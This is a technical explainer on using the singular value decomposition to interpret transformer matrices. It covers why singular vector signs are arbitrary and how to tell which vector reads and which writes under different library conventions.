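# Sign and role in the singular value decomposition of a neural network's matrices

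## The singular value decomposition of a network's matrices

The singular value decomposition (SVD) expresses a matrix as a sum of simple matrices, in order of size. Every real matrix has one, and people have long used it to compress images and find the main patterns in tables of data. Since about 2022, some researchers have also used it to understand neural networks. They decompose the matrices that a language model learned in training and interpret the resulting vectors as concepts that the model stores, detects or promotes.

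A language model is largely a chain of matrix multiplications with simple nonlinear functions in between. A layer multiplies a vector x (a list of numbers) by a matrix W and passes on the product Wx. W can hold tens of millions of numbers, which individually usually mean nothing to a human reader. Most methods for interpreting W involve running the model over a lot of text or training a second network to interpret the first, but the SVD can be computed from W alone in a few minutes.

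### Measure, scale, add

Suppose W has m rows and n columns. Its decomposition is

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

The numbers σ are the singular values, which are non-negative and ordered from largest to smallest. The vectors v are the right singular vectors, with n entries each, and the vectors u are the left singular vectors, with m entries each. Each set is orthonormal, meaning its vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The number r of terms with σ above zero is the rank of W. A single term σuvᵀ is called a *singular component*.

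What a component does becomes clear once W multiplies an input:

Wx = σ₁(v₁·x)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·x)u₂ + … + σᵣ(vᵣ·x)uᵣ

The component measures x against v, by the product v·x, scales the result by σ, and adds that much of u to the output. So v is its *reading direction* and u is its *writing direction*. (This assumes that vectors are columns and that a layer computes Wx. Part of the literature writes xW instead, and then left and right trade places.)

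A two-by-two example has everything in it. Take σ₁ = 2, u₁ = (1, 1)/√2, v₁ = (1, 0), and σ₂ = 1, u₂ = (1, −1)/√2, v₂ = (0, 1). The first component is a matrix with the rows (√2, 0) and (√2, 0), the second has the rows (0, 1/√2) and (0, −1/√2), and their sum is

```
W  =  |  1.414    0.707  |
      |  1.414   −0.707  |
```

For the input x = (1, 0), the measurements are v₁·x = 1 and v₂·x = 0, so the first component adds 2u₁ = (1.414, 1.414) to the output and the second adds nothing. Multiplying W by x directly gives the same answer, the first column of W. For x = (1, −2), the second measurement is −2, and the output is 2u₁ − 2u₂ = (0, 2.828). When a measurement is negative, its component adds to the output in the direction of −u.

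The decomposition also has a geometric definition. The vector v₁ is the input of length 1 that W stretches the most, σ₁ is the factor by which W stretches it, and u₁ is the direction in which it comes out. The vector v₂ is the most-stretched input of length 1 at right angles to v₁, and so on. The first k components therefore sum to the closest rank-k approximation to W, measured by the sum of squared errors over the entries. In the example, the squared entries of W add up to 5, which is 2² + 1², and the first component accounts for 4 of the 5.

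This is why people who read matrices start with the components that have the largest σ. But v₁ is the most stretched of all possible inputs of length 1, not just those the layer receives. If the layer's actual inputs are nearly at right angles to v₁, the largest component contributes very little, even if its σ is large.

### The matrices in a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, or hybrids with many transformer layers. A transformer turns each token (a word or a piece of a word) into a vector, and each layer adds its output to that vector. The running sum is called the *residual stream*. Layers read from it by multiplying it by a matrix, and write to it by adding a matrix product to it. The terms "read" and "write" come from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

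Elhage and colleagues point out that the stream has no privileged coordinates. Rotating it, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So there is little reason to expect the 17th coordinate of the stream to mean anything, and some reason to look for meaningful directions. The SVD suits this situation because its vectors rotate with the stream and so do not depend on the choice of coordinates.

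Each layer of a standard transformer has an attention part and a part known as the multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Attention consists of several heads that work in parallel and move information from one token to another. A head has four learned matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O (for query, key, value and output), and Elhage and colleagues multiply them in pairs:

- The *value-output matrix* W_O·W_V determines what the head writes at one token for what it reads at another. (Other names are OV and VO.)
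- The *query-key matrix* W_Qᵀ·W_K determines how much the head attends from token i to token j, through the score xᵢᵀW_QᵀW_Kxⱼ. A component of this matrix contributes σ(u·xᵢ)(v·xⱼ) to the score, so it measures both tokens and writes nothing.

Both products are as wide as the residual stream, which can have thousands of dimensions. But neither can have more nonzero singular values than the head has internal dimensions, often only 64 or 128.

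The MLP handles each token separately. Its first matrix, W_in, turns the stream into a longer vector of "neurons", typically four times as long. A nonlinear function acts on each neuron, and the second matrix, W_out, turns the result back into a vector of the stream's length. Because of the nonlinear function, the MLP as a whole has no SVD, though each matrix has one. Many newer models use gated MLPs, which have a third matrix, W_gate. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) gives the output of a gated MLP as W_out(f(W_gate·x) ⊙ W_in·x), where f is the nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

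Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, apply the singular value decomposition to value-output, query-key and both MLP matrices. They first append a constant 1 to the input so that each layer's biases (its additive constants) become part of the matrix. They then learn a weight between 0 and 1 for every component, and look for a small set of components that still reproduces the model's behaviour on a given task.

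All of these matrices are weights, which stay fixed once training ends. A *state matrix* instead holds values that the model computes as it runs. People decompose two kinds of state matrix, one of which is a recurrent memory. Hybrid models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 replace most of their attention layers with layers that compress the whole preceding text into a fixed-size matrix H. In the basic version described in *SinkState* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), each token shrinks H a little and then adds the product of a value vector and a transposed key vector. The layer multiplies H by a query vector to get an output. *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (2026) describes such a state as an associative memory that the queries address. The stored value-key pairs are generally not singular components, despite their similar form, because the keys of different tokens need not be at right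 angles. The SVD reorganises the sum of these pairs and shows how few directions the memory uses. In the three models that Jiang and colleagues profiled, the top 2 to 15 of up to 128 components held 99% of the state's energy (its sum of squared entries).

The other kind of matrix is a stack of hidden states. For example, stacking the residual stream vectors from ten tokens as rows gives a matrix with ten rows and, say, 4,096 columns. Its right singular vectors are directions in the residual stream, and each left singular vector has one entry per token. The model never multiplies anything by this matrix, so the terms "reading" and "writing" don't literally apply to it.

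### Low-rank edits

Components are also a convenient unit for changing a model. A *low-rank edit* adds to W a matrix ΔW that is the sum of only a few components σuvᵀ. If ΔW has a single component, the layer adds a multiple of u to its output whenever the input has some v in it.

The most widely used edits of this kind come from LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021 as a way to train an existing model further with less compute and memory. LoRA keeps W fixed and learns ΔW = BA, where B has only r columns and A only r rows. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with r = 8, this means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

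The components of a LoRA edit come from the singular value decomposition of the product BA. The columns of B and the rows of A are not singular vectors. They need not be orthonormal, and they are not unique, since BG and G⁻¹A have the same product for any invertible r-by-r matrix G. A *weight difference*, written ΔW, is a model's edited or fine-tuned weights minus its original weights. Its components also come from decomposing the whole matrix, which need not have low rank.

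### From a direction to a list of words

The vectors u and v are lists of numbers, and the usual way to interpret them is *vocabulary projection*. At its last step, a transformer multiplies the residual stream by an output embedding, a matrix with one row per token in the vocabulary, to get a score for every token. An analyst can multiply any other vector of the right length by the same matrix. According to Avrahamy and colleagues, the vector most strongly promotes the tokens with the highest scores and suppresses those with the lowest.

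In 2022, Beren Millidge and Sid Black combined the SVD with projection onto the vocabulary in *The Singular Value Decompositions of Transformer Weight Matrices Are Highly Interpretable*. They used GPT-2, a family of small OpenAI models then three years old. They decomposed a value-output matrix, W_in or W_out, took the singular vectors with the same dimension as the residual stream, projected them onto the vocabulary and looked at the top tokens. For W_in, these vectors are reading directions, so the top tokens describe what the layer detects using words that the same direction would favour as output. This is a looser use of the projection than for a writing direction.

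The lists often had a clear theme. In one attention head near the end of GPT-2 medium, one component's list was about writing, others were about recordings, newspapers and journals, and another was about social media. In a different head, the components had unrelated themes, such as frost, rain, dogs and the undead. The first component of a matrix was usually uninformative, listing only the most common words. Random matrices put through the same steps gave lists with no theme.

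Impressions like these are easy to cherry-pick, so Millidge and Black tried to count how many directions were interpretable. They first went through 40 directions from the W_in of each of GPT-2 medium's 24 layers by hand, which meant reading 960 token lists in about six hours. They accepted a direction if roughly 70 to 80% of its tokens fitted one theme, and rejected it if the list clearly mixed several. The share they accepted rose with depth, and most directions in the first few layers failed. They then repeated the exercise with GPT-3, using one prompt to have it name a list's common theme and a second to have it check whether that theme really fitted. A direction counted as interpretable only if it passed both steps. Over the first 30 directions of the MLP matrices in three sizes of GPT-2, about 70 to 80% passed. The share was often 40 to 50% in early layers and 80 to 90% in late ones.

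How much weight can the 70 to 80% bear? Some, but it is a soft number. The two counts agreed that later layers are easier to read. They disagreed about which components are: by hand, the first directions and the much later ones did worse than those in between, while GPT-3 found roughly the same share all the way down, a mismatch that Millidge and Black themselves flagged as major. They also warned that GPT-3 tended to find themes that weren't there, and that the second prompt only partly cured it. And a coherent list shows that a direction lines up with related words in the output embedding, which is not yet evidence that the model uses the direction for that subject. (They did test this on a small scale, by deleting components. They also noticed that the lowest-scoring tokens often had a theme of their own.)

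### The approach since GPT-2

Researchers still use this idea, including on the GPT-2 family, where it began. In *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Xue and Andrzejak (2026) split the MLP matrices of GPT-2 models into what they call detector-effector units. In each unit, one singular vector detects a pattern in the input and controls how strongly a second, coupled vector contributes to the output. They also measure how much each unit contributes directly to a prediction, which goes beyond reading word lists. The main advantage they claim is speed. They report that the SVD finds the dominant pathways orders of magnitude faster than a sparse autoencoder, the standard tool for finding concepts in a model, which is a second network that has to be trained on the first one's activity.

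*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) applies the SVD to a different matrix, the output embedding, in three newer models (GPT-OSS-120B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B). The left singular vectors of this matrix have one entry per token, so they need no projection. Miyashita lists the top 20 tokens for each of the first 30 vectors. In GPT-OSS-120B, one vector gives software terms and another gives the vocabulary of formal specifications. In Gemma, the leading vector gives English words spelled with the long s, as in old printed books, and in Qwen several vectors give Korean characters. Miyashita uses these lists to draw conclusions about what each company put in its training data. The old spellings plausibly reflect old books somewhere in the data, but a singular vector is not enough to establish the paper's further claim that such a list reveals a "curation philosophy".

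*Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD* (Manvi and Tajreen, 2026) provides the most useful check on word lists. It treats v as the trigger, u as the direction written and σ as the strength in Gemma-2-2B, then adds u to the model's residual stream to see which tokens gain. In the last layer, the changes agreed well with the vocabulary projection of u, with a rank correlation of about 0.91 for MLP directions (1 would mean an identical token order). For the MLPs of the first six layers, the correlation was between −0.03 and 0.07. A word list from those layers is therefore almost no guide to how the direction affects the output, which may be part of why Millidge and Black found so few readable directions in early layers.

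Manvi and Tajreen also cut each matrix into blocks of columns and took the SVD of each block separately. In the W_out of the layer with index 12, a typical direction from a block captured 12.2 percentage points more of the layer's actual output, measured by squared length, than a random direction did. The margin was 1.5 points for directions from the SVD of the whole matrix. Both decompositions are mathematically correct, so the directions an analyst finds for this layer depend on where the matrix is cut.

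The software also affects which words an analyst sees. Miyashita's published code prints only the highest-scoring tokens of each vector. Because u and v can change sign together without changing the matrix, the SVD routine determines which end of the direction is printed. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, observe that several studies of attention assumed the step from vector to concept without a sound justification. When a component is said to "be" the concept shared by a list of words, which parts of that reading come from the matrix, and which from the analyst or the software?

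## Why the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary

The software's choice of which end to print arises for every component of every matrix, and extra numerical precision does not remove it.

### Two minus signs cancel

The entry of uvᵀ in row i and column j is the product uᵢvⱼ. Replacing u and v by −u and −v turns it into (−uᵢ)(−vⱼ), which is uᵢvⱼ again. Every entry stays the same, so

(−u)(−v)ᵀ = uvᵀ

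Replacing u and v with −u and −v is a *joint sign flip*. When the component acts on an input x, the measurement v·x and the writing direction u both change sign, so the output σ(v·x)u stays the same. The new vectors still have length 1 and are perpendicular to the same vectors as before, and σ is still non-negative, so the decomposition's other requirements are also met.

An analyst can flip each component independently of the others, so a matrix of rank r has at least 2ʳ decompositions. If its non-zero singular values are all different, it has exactly 2ʳ. The reason is that each v is an eigenvector of WᵀW: multiplying v by WᵀW gives σ²v. When no other component has the same σ, the vectors with this property lie on a single line, and a line through the origin contains only two vectors of length 1, v and −v. Choosing one of them also fixes u, because Wv = σu. (If two singular values are equal,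 their vectors can also rotate into one another, and there are infinitely many decompositions.)

The two-by-two example above therefore has four decompositions. A value-output matrix with 64 different non-zero singular values has 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion.

The same proof takes one line in matrix form. Let the columns of U be the left vectors, the columns of V the right vectors, and the diagonal entries of S the singular values, so that W = USVᵀ. Kanavati, Katsnith and Tsuneki (2023) point out in *σ-PCA* that a diagonal matrix D of +1s and −1s commutes with S. Since DD is the identity, (UD)S(VD)ᵀ = UDSDVᵀ = USVᵀ. They call this freedom to choose signs trivial compared with rotation, which mixes directions together. That is fair if the goal is to find the axes, but less so if the goal is to label a direction with its top words, since flipping the sign gives a different list.

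### Flipping one vector only

If only u changes sign, the component becomes −σuvᵀ, and the components no longer sum to W. In the two-by-two example, flipping the sign of u₁ but not v₁ negates the first column of the matrix.

It is easy to give a pair of singular vectors mismatched signs by accident if you compute the left ones as eigenvectors of WWᵀ and the right ones separately as eigenvectors of WᵀW. Gilbert Strang does this in a linear algebra lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare, using the matrix with rows (4, 4) and (−3, 3). Strang first finds that WᵀW has eigenvectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalues 32 and 18. WWᵀ is diagonal, with 32 and 18 on its diagonal, so Strang takes (1, 0) and (0, 1) as its eigenvectors. Multiplying the factors gives the rows (4, 4) and (3, −3), so the second row has the wrong sign. Strang leaves the problem for the next lecture.

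Each vector was correct for its own eigenvalue problem. But (0, −1) is as good an eigenvector of WWᵀ as (0, 1), and WWᵀ alone doesn't determine which of them goes with (1, −1)/√2. We can find the right one by applying W, since W(1, −1)/√2 = (0, −6)/√2, which is √18 times (0, −1). Computing v first and then u as Wv/σ ensures that the signs match.

With r components, there are 2ʳ ways to choose the signs of the left vectors and 2ʳ ways to choose those of the right. Only 2ʳ of the 4ʳ combinations rebuild W, so if each sign were a coin toss, computing the two sets separately would rebuild W with probability 1/2ʳ. A user of the numerical package MATLAB ran into this mismatch and asked in *svd(A) vs. eig(A'*A) and eig(A*A')* (2013) whether it violated the SVD theorem. It does not, because the theorem guarantees only that matching pairs exist.

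### Where a negative eigenvalue goes

An eigenvector a of a square matrix M satisfies Ma = λa, and the eigenvalue λ can be negative. Replacing a by −a leaves λ unchanged, so the sign of λ is a property of M, and a negative λ means that M reverses the direction of a. Singular values cannot be negative, so someone used to eigenvalues may wonder how the singular value decomposition represents this reversal.

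Take a vector a of length 1 and the matrix −aaᵀ. It turns a into −a, so its eigenvalue is −1. Its SVD has one component, with singular value 1:

−aaᵀ = 1 · (−a)aᵀ

For the matrix −aaᵀ, where a is a unit vector, we can take u = −a and v = a. Flipping both signs gives u = a and v = −a. In both cases u = −v, so the matrix's minus sign is expressed by the relation between the two vectors. The matrix +aaᵀ also has singular value 1, but with u = v. It keeps the part of the input along a, while −aaᵀ reverses that part, yet a plot of their singular values would look identical.

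The product u·v distinguishes aaᵀ from −aaᵀ, because it is 1 for the first and −1 for the second. Flipping the signs of both u and v does not change it. More generally, a matrix with the single component σuvᵀ maps u to σ(v·u)u, so σ(u·v) is its eigenvalue for u. This comparison makes sense for a value-output matrix, whose two vectors both belong to the residual stream. For W_in, u·v is undefined because u has one entry per neuron and v has one per dimension of the stream.

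### What survives a flip

The second component of the two-by-two example has σ = 1, u = (0.707, −0.707) and v = (0, 1). Suppose the two output coordinates are a model's scores for the words "hot" and "cold", and the input is x = (1, −2).

| Quantity | Before the flip | After the flip |
|---|---|---|
| Singular value σ | 1 | 1 |
| uvᵀ | rows (0, 0.707), (0, −0.707) | the same |
| uuᵀ | rows (0.5, −0.5), (−0.5, 0.5) | the same |
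| vvᵀ | rows (0, 0), (0, 1) | the same |
| Output σ(v·x)u | (−1.414, 1.414) | the same |
| Measurement v·x | −2 | 2 |
| Is the activation positive? | no | yes |
| Top token of u | hot | cold |

The first five rows are *sign-invariant*. The matrices uuᵀ and vvᵀ are projections. Multiplying a vector by uuᵀ keeps the part that lies along the axis of u, and replacing u with −u gives the same result. The last three rows depend on the choice of sign, which W does not determine.

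The cosine between u and another vector changes sign when u does, but its absolute value stays the same. This matters when comparing vectors from two decompositions. *VDW-GNNs* (2025), a paper on neural networks for geometric graphs, flips vectors so that the inner products between them are non-negative. That works for comparing axes, but it can hide a real difference between components. Suppose two models have components with u·u′ = −0.98 and v·v′ = 0.98. The absolute cosines suggest a near-perfect match, yet for the same input the two components write in nearly opposite directions. The product (u·u′)(v·v′) is about −0.96, which shows the opposition, and flipping both vectors of either component doesn't change it.

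We can test a claim about a component by replacing u with −u and v with −v and checking whether the claim still holds. "This component promotes 'hot'" fails, because it was based only on the top token of u, which changes when u changes sign. "For the input (1, −2), this component raises 'cold' and lowers 'hot'" passes. So does "the inputs (1, −2) and (1, 3) push the scores in opposite directions", because v·x changes sign for both inputs. "The component is active on French text" fails if "active" means that v·x is positive, and passes if it means that v·x is far from zero.

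An analyst can also run the test in code by multiplying both vectors in a random selection of the pairs by −1 and repeating the analysis. Any label or plot that changes depends on the signs the SVD routine happened to return. A claim can pass this test and still be false.

### How software comes by its signs

A program has to return something, so it returns one of the 2ʳ decompositions. Bro, Acar and Kolda (2007), in *Resolving the Sign Ambiguity in the Singular Value Decomposition*, describe the sign as a by-product of steps that keep the calculation numerically stable, and essentially as good as random. Their first demonstration uses a four-by-four matrix:

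```
|  4   22    3    5 |
|  1    5    1    1 |
| 11   69   10   14 |
| 11   69   10   14 |
```

MATLAB had two standard routines for the SVD, `svd` and `svds`, which use different algorithms. For the first left singular vector, `svd` returned (−0.22, −0.05, −0.69, −0.69) and `svds` returned the same numbers without the minus signs. The second and third pairs were also flipped. (The fourth singular value is zero because the last two rows are identical.) So the routines had returned two of the eight valid decompositions. The algorithm behind `svds` also has a random component, so it can return different signs for the same matrix on different runs.

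The second example is a table from *Time* magazine, with ten countries as rows. The columns give liquor, wine and beer consumption, life expectancy and the rate of heart disease. Every number in the table is positive, but the first right singular vector came out as (−0.008, −0.068, −0.321, −0.320, −0.889). Someone who read this vector as the typical country's profile would conclude that wine consumption and life expectancy are negative.

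The table determines that the five entries of v₁ share a sign. If v₁ had both positive and negative entries, they would partly cancel in Wv₁. Making them all positive would give an input that W stretches more, but v₁ is by definition the input that W stretches most. The same argument works for making them all negative, so it doesn't determine which of the two vectors to return. Cleve Moler, MATLAB's original author, writes "take your pick" in MathWorks' *Bug Report Revives Interest in SVD Option of “Eigshow”* (2016), and adds that MATLAB always returns the negative one. He then flips the vector by hand to match a figure.

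The negative sign likely comes from a Householder reflection, a step that LAPACK, the standard library behind many SVD routines, uses to simplify a matrix before finding its singular values. The reflection turns a column x into a multiple of the first axis, either +‖x‖ or −‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the column's length. To build the reflection, the program subtracts this target from x. If x already points almost along the positive first axis, choosing +‖x‖ means subtracting two nearly equal numbers, which loses digits. LAPACK therefore chooses the sign opposite to that of the column's first entry, as the Python version in Roesler (2025) shows. For example, the column (3, 4) becomes (−5, 0). In an all-positive matrix the first entry is always positive, so the first reflection always produces a negative number, for numerical reasons unrelated to wine or heart disease.

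Zhong (2025), in *How does the svd function determine or fix the phase of singular vectors?*, asked how MATLAB standardises the signs of singular vectors, and Christine Tobler answered that it does not. In the same thread, John D'Errico decomposed a random five-by-five matrix of positive numbers, and the first left and right singular vectors again had all negative entries. He then flipped the signs of the second pair and rebuilt the matrix. The rounding errors, around 10⁻¹⁶, were identical with either choice of sign, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one.

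Most work on language models uses PyTorch, where the choice of sign can depend on the machine. PyTorch uses different SVD routines on CPUs and GPUs, according to the documentation of *torch.svd*. According to the documentation of its replacement, *torch.linalg.svd*, different hardware and software may return different vectors, and a training objective must not depend on the choice. Someone who prints only the top tokens of each vector could therefore get a different list for the same model after moving the analysis from a laptop to a server.

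Signs can also change when the matrix changes slightly. Bro and colleagues took 265 photographs of ten people, made each one a column of pixel values, and computed the SVD for a random 200 of them at a time. Each left singular vector has one entry per pixel, so they could display it as a picture, known as an eigenface. Between runs the second eigenface, and occasionally the third, turned into its photographic negative, with light and dark exchanged. The same thing can happen between two checkpoints of a model in training, and it can ruin an average. If half the runs return v and the other half −v, the mean is zero, even though every run found the same axis. Averaging vvᵀ avoids this. (Bro and colleagues' own solution is a rule that takes the sign from the data.)

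Arbitrary signs can enter a model's own computation. In *SVD-ViT*, Murata and Hotta (2026) decompose the hidden states of a vision transformer, a model that treats patches of an image as tokens. The leading left singular vectors tend to pick out the image's foreground, with positive entries for some images and negative entries for others. Murata and Hotta multiply each transposed left vector by the hidden states and feed the result, σvᵀ, to the next layer as a new token, so a sign flip negates the whole token. They warn that this may make training unstable and recommend keeping the signs consistent. Accuracy on a dataset of bird species still rose from 84.5% to 86.7% in their best single-module version, though the inconsistent signs may have reduced the gain.

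## Which singular vector reads and which writes

Flipping the signs of both vectors in a component reverses their directions but does not swap which one reads and which one writes. How the model applies the matrix determines which vector the layer measures its input against. Identifying the concept that vector carries is a separate and much harder problem. A label such as "the river component" names a concept without specifying the role, so it is unclear whether the layer detects rivers or promotes the word "river".

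### Left and right are positions in a formula

The roles of the left and right singular vectors depend on which side of the matrix the input enters from. In the examples so far the layer computed Wx, so v read and u wrote. A layer that computes xW, with x as a row, does the opposite:

xW = σ₁(x·u₁)v₁ᵀ + σ₂(x·u₂)v₂ᵀ + …

When a layer computes xW instead of Wx, u reads and v writes. In the two-by-two example, the layer computed Wx, and the input v₁ = (1, 0) gave 2u₁. If the layer computes xW with the same W, the input u₁ = (0.707, 0.707) gives (2, 0), which is 2v₁. The input v₁ gives the first row of W, (1.414, 0.707), which is not a multiple of u₁ or v₁.

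Published work uses both conventions. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) decomposes value-output matrices from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It stacks tokens as rows, so the left singular vectors read and the right ones write. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) studies fine-tuned language models with layers of the form Wa, where a is the activation vector, so the left singular vectors write and the right ones read. Both papers are correct for their own matrices, but a reader who applied the first paper's convention to the second would swap the reading and writing vectors in every component.

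Ahmad and colleagues also use row vectors. They append a constant 1 to the input, so a reading vector has one more entry than the residual stream has dimensions. In their value-output matrices, only the left singular vectors have this extra entry, so the left vectors read and the right vectors write.

Millidge and Black swap left and right when they define the SVD, calling the rows of U the right singular vectors and the columns of V the left ones. Later in the same post they call V the "right singular matrix" and take its rows, which is the standard usage for the form M = USV that they write. The mistake probably did no harm, because they said to use whichever set of vectors has the length of the residual stream. That rule picks out one set for an MLP matrix, but not for a value-output matrix, where both sets have that length.

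### What the libraries store and return

The convention in a paper may also differ from the one in the code. According to its documentation, PyTorch's *Linear* layer computes xAᵀ + b and stores A with one row per output. Multiplying a row x by Aᵀ gives the same numbers as multiplying A by x as a column, so the stored matrix follows the Wx convention even though the formula starts with x. A layer with 20 inputs and 30 outputs stores a 30-by-20 matrix, and its right singular vectors read the input.

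GPT-2, where much of this research began, is an exception. The Hugging Face version uses a layer called Conv1D, which the library's *Custom Layers and Utilities* describes as a linear layer with transposed weights. In the forum thread *Some clarification on Conv1D*, a user confirmed this by running random inputs through a Conv1D layer and getting matching results from PyTorch's linear function after transposing the weights. So in the stored GPT-2 matrices, the left singular vectors read and the right ones write. A script written for GPT-2 will swap the roles if it is run on a newer model with ordinary linear layers.

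The SVD routine is a second source of error, because some routines return V and others return its transpose. PyTorch's older function, `torch.svd`, returns V, whose columns are the right singular vectors. Its replacement, `torch.linalg.svd`, returns the transpose, Vh, whose rows are the right singular vectors. NumPy also returns the transpose, while MATLAB and TensorFlow return V. For a while, `torch.linalg.svd` returned Vh in a field named V, until *Change name for namedtuple return of torch.linalg.svd* corrected the name.

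Taking a row from a matrix whose columns are the singular vectors often raises no error. Suppose V has the columns (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Its first row, (0.6, −0.8), has the right number of entries and length 1, but it contains the first entry of each singular vector and is not itself a singular vector. An analyst could still project it onto the vocabulary and get a list of words.

A missing transpose is easier to catch when the matrix is rectangular. In the PyTorch forum thread *Performance of Right-Facing vs Left-Facing matmuls*, Neel Nanda, a co-author of the transformer-circuits framework, left out a transpose in a product of the residual stream and W_in. Someone replied that the code would fail because the dimensions didn't match. With a square value-output matrix, code with the same mistake would run and return the wrong answer.

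### Testing the roles

Every correct decomposition satisfies Wv = σu, and also uᵀW = σvᵀ. Checking the first equation on the stored matrix therefore shows that the analyst has extracted the vectors properly, with matching signs, but it can't show how the model uses them. For that, the vector has to go through the model's own layer:

```
torch.allclose(layer(v) - layer(0*v), s*u, atol=1e-4)
```

An analyst can test the roles by feeding v into the layer and subtracting the layer's response to a zero vector, which removes the bias. If the result is σu, then v reads and u writes. A result of −σu means the vectors have mismatched signs, as in Strang's lecture example. If feeding in u gives σv instead, the roles are reversed. For an attention head, the analyst can apply the value matrix and then the output matrix, without the attention weights.

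### Roles in each matrix

With every matrix in the Wx convention, the roles are as follows.

| Matrix | v | u | Can project onto the vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-output | reads the stream at the attended token | writes to the stream at the attending token | both |
| Query-key | reads the attended token (key side) | reads the attending token (query side) | both |
| W_in and W_gate | reads the stream | writes to the neurons | v only |
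| W_out | reads the neurons | writes to the stream | u only |
| W_O, all heads together | reads the heads' internal values | writes to the stream | u only |

The query-key matrix differs from the others because both of its singular vectors read. Each component adds σ(u·xᵢ)(v·xⱼ) to the attention score. If σ = 2, dot products of 3 and 1 add 6 to the score, as do −3 and −1, while 3 and −1 subtract 6. The component raises the score when the two dot products have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs. Flipping the signs of u and v together reverses both dot products, so the score doesn't change. If u·xᵢ is zero, the component has no effect on where token i attends, however strongly the other tokens match v.

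The labels of this matrix also stay the same whether vectors are written as columns or rows. People who use columns write the matrix as W_QᵀW_K, and people who use rows write it as W_QW_Kᵀ. The individual weights in one convention are the transposes of those in the other, so the two products are the same matrix, and u belongs to the query side in both. It would move to the key side only if the formula put the key first.

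Ahmad and colleagues treat query-key matrices differently for a related reason. When their method scales down a component of a value-output or MLP matrix, it replaces what was removed with activations from an altered prompt. For a query-key matrix, it adds no replacement. A head converts all its scores into attention weights with a single softmax, which makes the weights positive and sum to 1. Ahmad and colleagues argue that a replacement would act as a second measure of similarity and interfere with the first.

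In an MLP, one of the two singular vectors in each component has an entry per neuron, so it is the wrong length for vocabulary projection. An analyst can list the neurons with the largest entries and look at what each one does, but then has to interpret those neurons too. The analyst also cannot simply pass the writing direction of W_in through W_out, because the nonlinear function comes in between. Suppose two components add 3 and −2 to the same neuron's input, and the function sets negative numbers to zero. The neuron outputs 1, but passing the two contributions through the function separately would give 3 and 0, which sum to 3.

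The output matrix W_O of a whole attention layer is often square, because in many models the heads' combined width equals the width of the residual stream. Code can therefore project either set of singular vectors onto the vocabulary without an error, but only the left vectors lie in the stream. The right vectors lie in the heads' internal coordinates, so the words they produce are meaningless. Zhong and Raghunathan decompose weight differences in this matrix and use the left vectors.

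### When a component writes along what it reads

For a value-output matrix, the product u·v shows how a component's output affects the direction that the component reads. Suppose first that a token attends only to itself. One component changes the token's vector from x to x + σ(v·x)u. Measuring the new vector against v gives

v·(x + σ(v·x)u) = (1 + σ(u·v))(v·x)

If u·v is positive, the component reinforces what it reads, and the measurement grows. If u·v is negative, the component writes against what it reads. The measurement then shrinks while σ(u·v) is above −1, reaches zero at −1, and changes sign below that. If u·v is zero, the component writes in a direction orthogonal to the one it reads, so the measurement stays the same. Unlike the top token of u, the sign of u·v is determined by the matrix, provided the component's σ differs from the others.

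Heads usually move information between tokens. If token i attends to token j with weight a, the component changes token i's measurement by aσ(u·v)(v·xⱼ). The weight a is never negative, so it cannot reverse the sign of this change. The component copies some of what it reads at token j into token i if u·v is positive, and writes the opposite if u·v is negative.

The two-by-two matrix has a component of each kind, if we let it act on a two-dimensional stream:

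- The first component has u₁·v₁ = 0.707 and σ₁ = 2. The input (1, 0) becomes (1, 0) + (1.414, 1.414) = (2.414, 1.414), so the measurement against v₁ rises from 1 to 2.414.
- The second has u₂·v₂ = −0.707 and σ₂ = 1. The input (0, 1) becomes (0, 1) + (0.707, −0.707) = (0.707, 0.293), and the measurement against v₂ falls from 1 to 0.293.

If the input is (−1, 0) instead, the measurement against v₁ goes from −1 to −2.414, which is also reinforcement. The inputs so far each activate only one component. The input (1, −2) activates both, and the output is (0, 2.828). The measurement against v₁ stays at 1 because the second component subtracts exactly what the first one adds. So u·v describes the effect of a single component, which can differ from the effect of the whole matrix.

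The sign of u·v means little when its value is small. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about ±1/64, or ±0.016, so a component with u·v = −0.01 does not meaningfully reinforce or oppose the direction it reads.

Normalisation can change the sign of u·v. Before a head reads the stream, most transformers rescale the vector to a standard size and multiply each coordinate by a learned weight. The rescaling changes only the strength of the effect, but the learned weights change the direction that the head reads. Take u = (0.6, −0.8) and v = (0.8, 0.6), so that u·v = 0. If the learned weights are (2, 1), the component responds to the stream along (1.6, 0.6), whose product with u is 0.48. With weights (1, 2), the direction is (0.8, 1.2) and the product is −0.48. Gentile and colleagues avoid this problem by multiplying the weights into the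 matrix before decomposing it, as anyone computing u·v should.

### Copying heads

The best-known use of this idea works with eigenvalues. Elhage and colleagues wanted an automatic way to find heads that copy, meaning that attending to a token raises that token's score. They multiplied each head's value-output matrix by the input embedding on one side and the output embedding on the other. The resulting matrix has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, and shows how attending to any token changes the score of every token. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own scores. Random matrices should have equal numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues, and many complex ones. In a one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads had eigenvalues positive enough for the heads to count as significantly copying, which matched the results of inspecting the matrices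 by hand.

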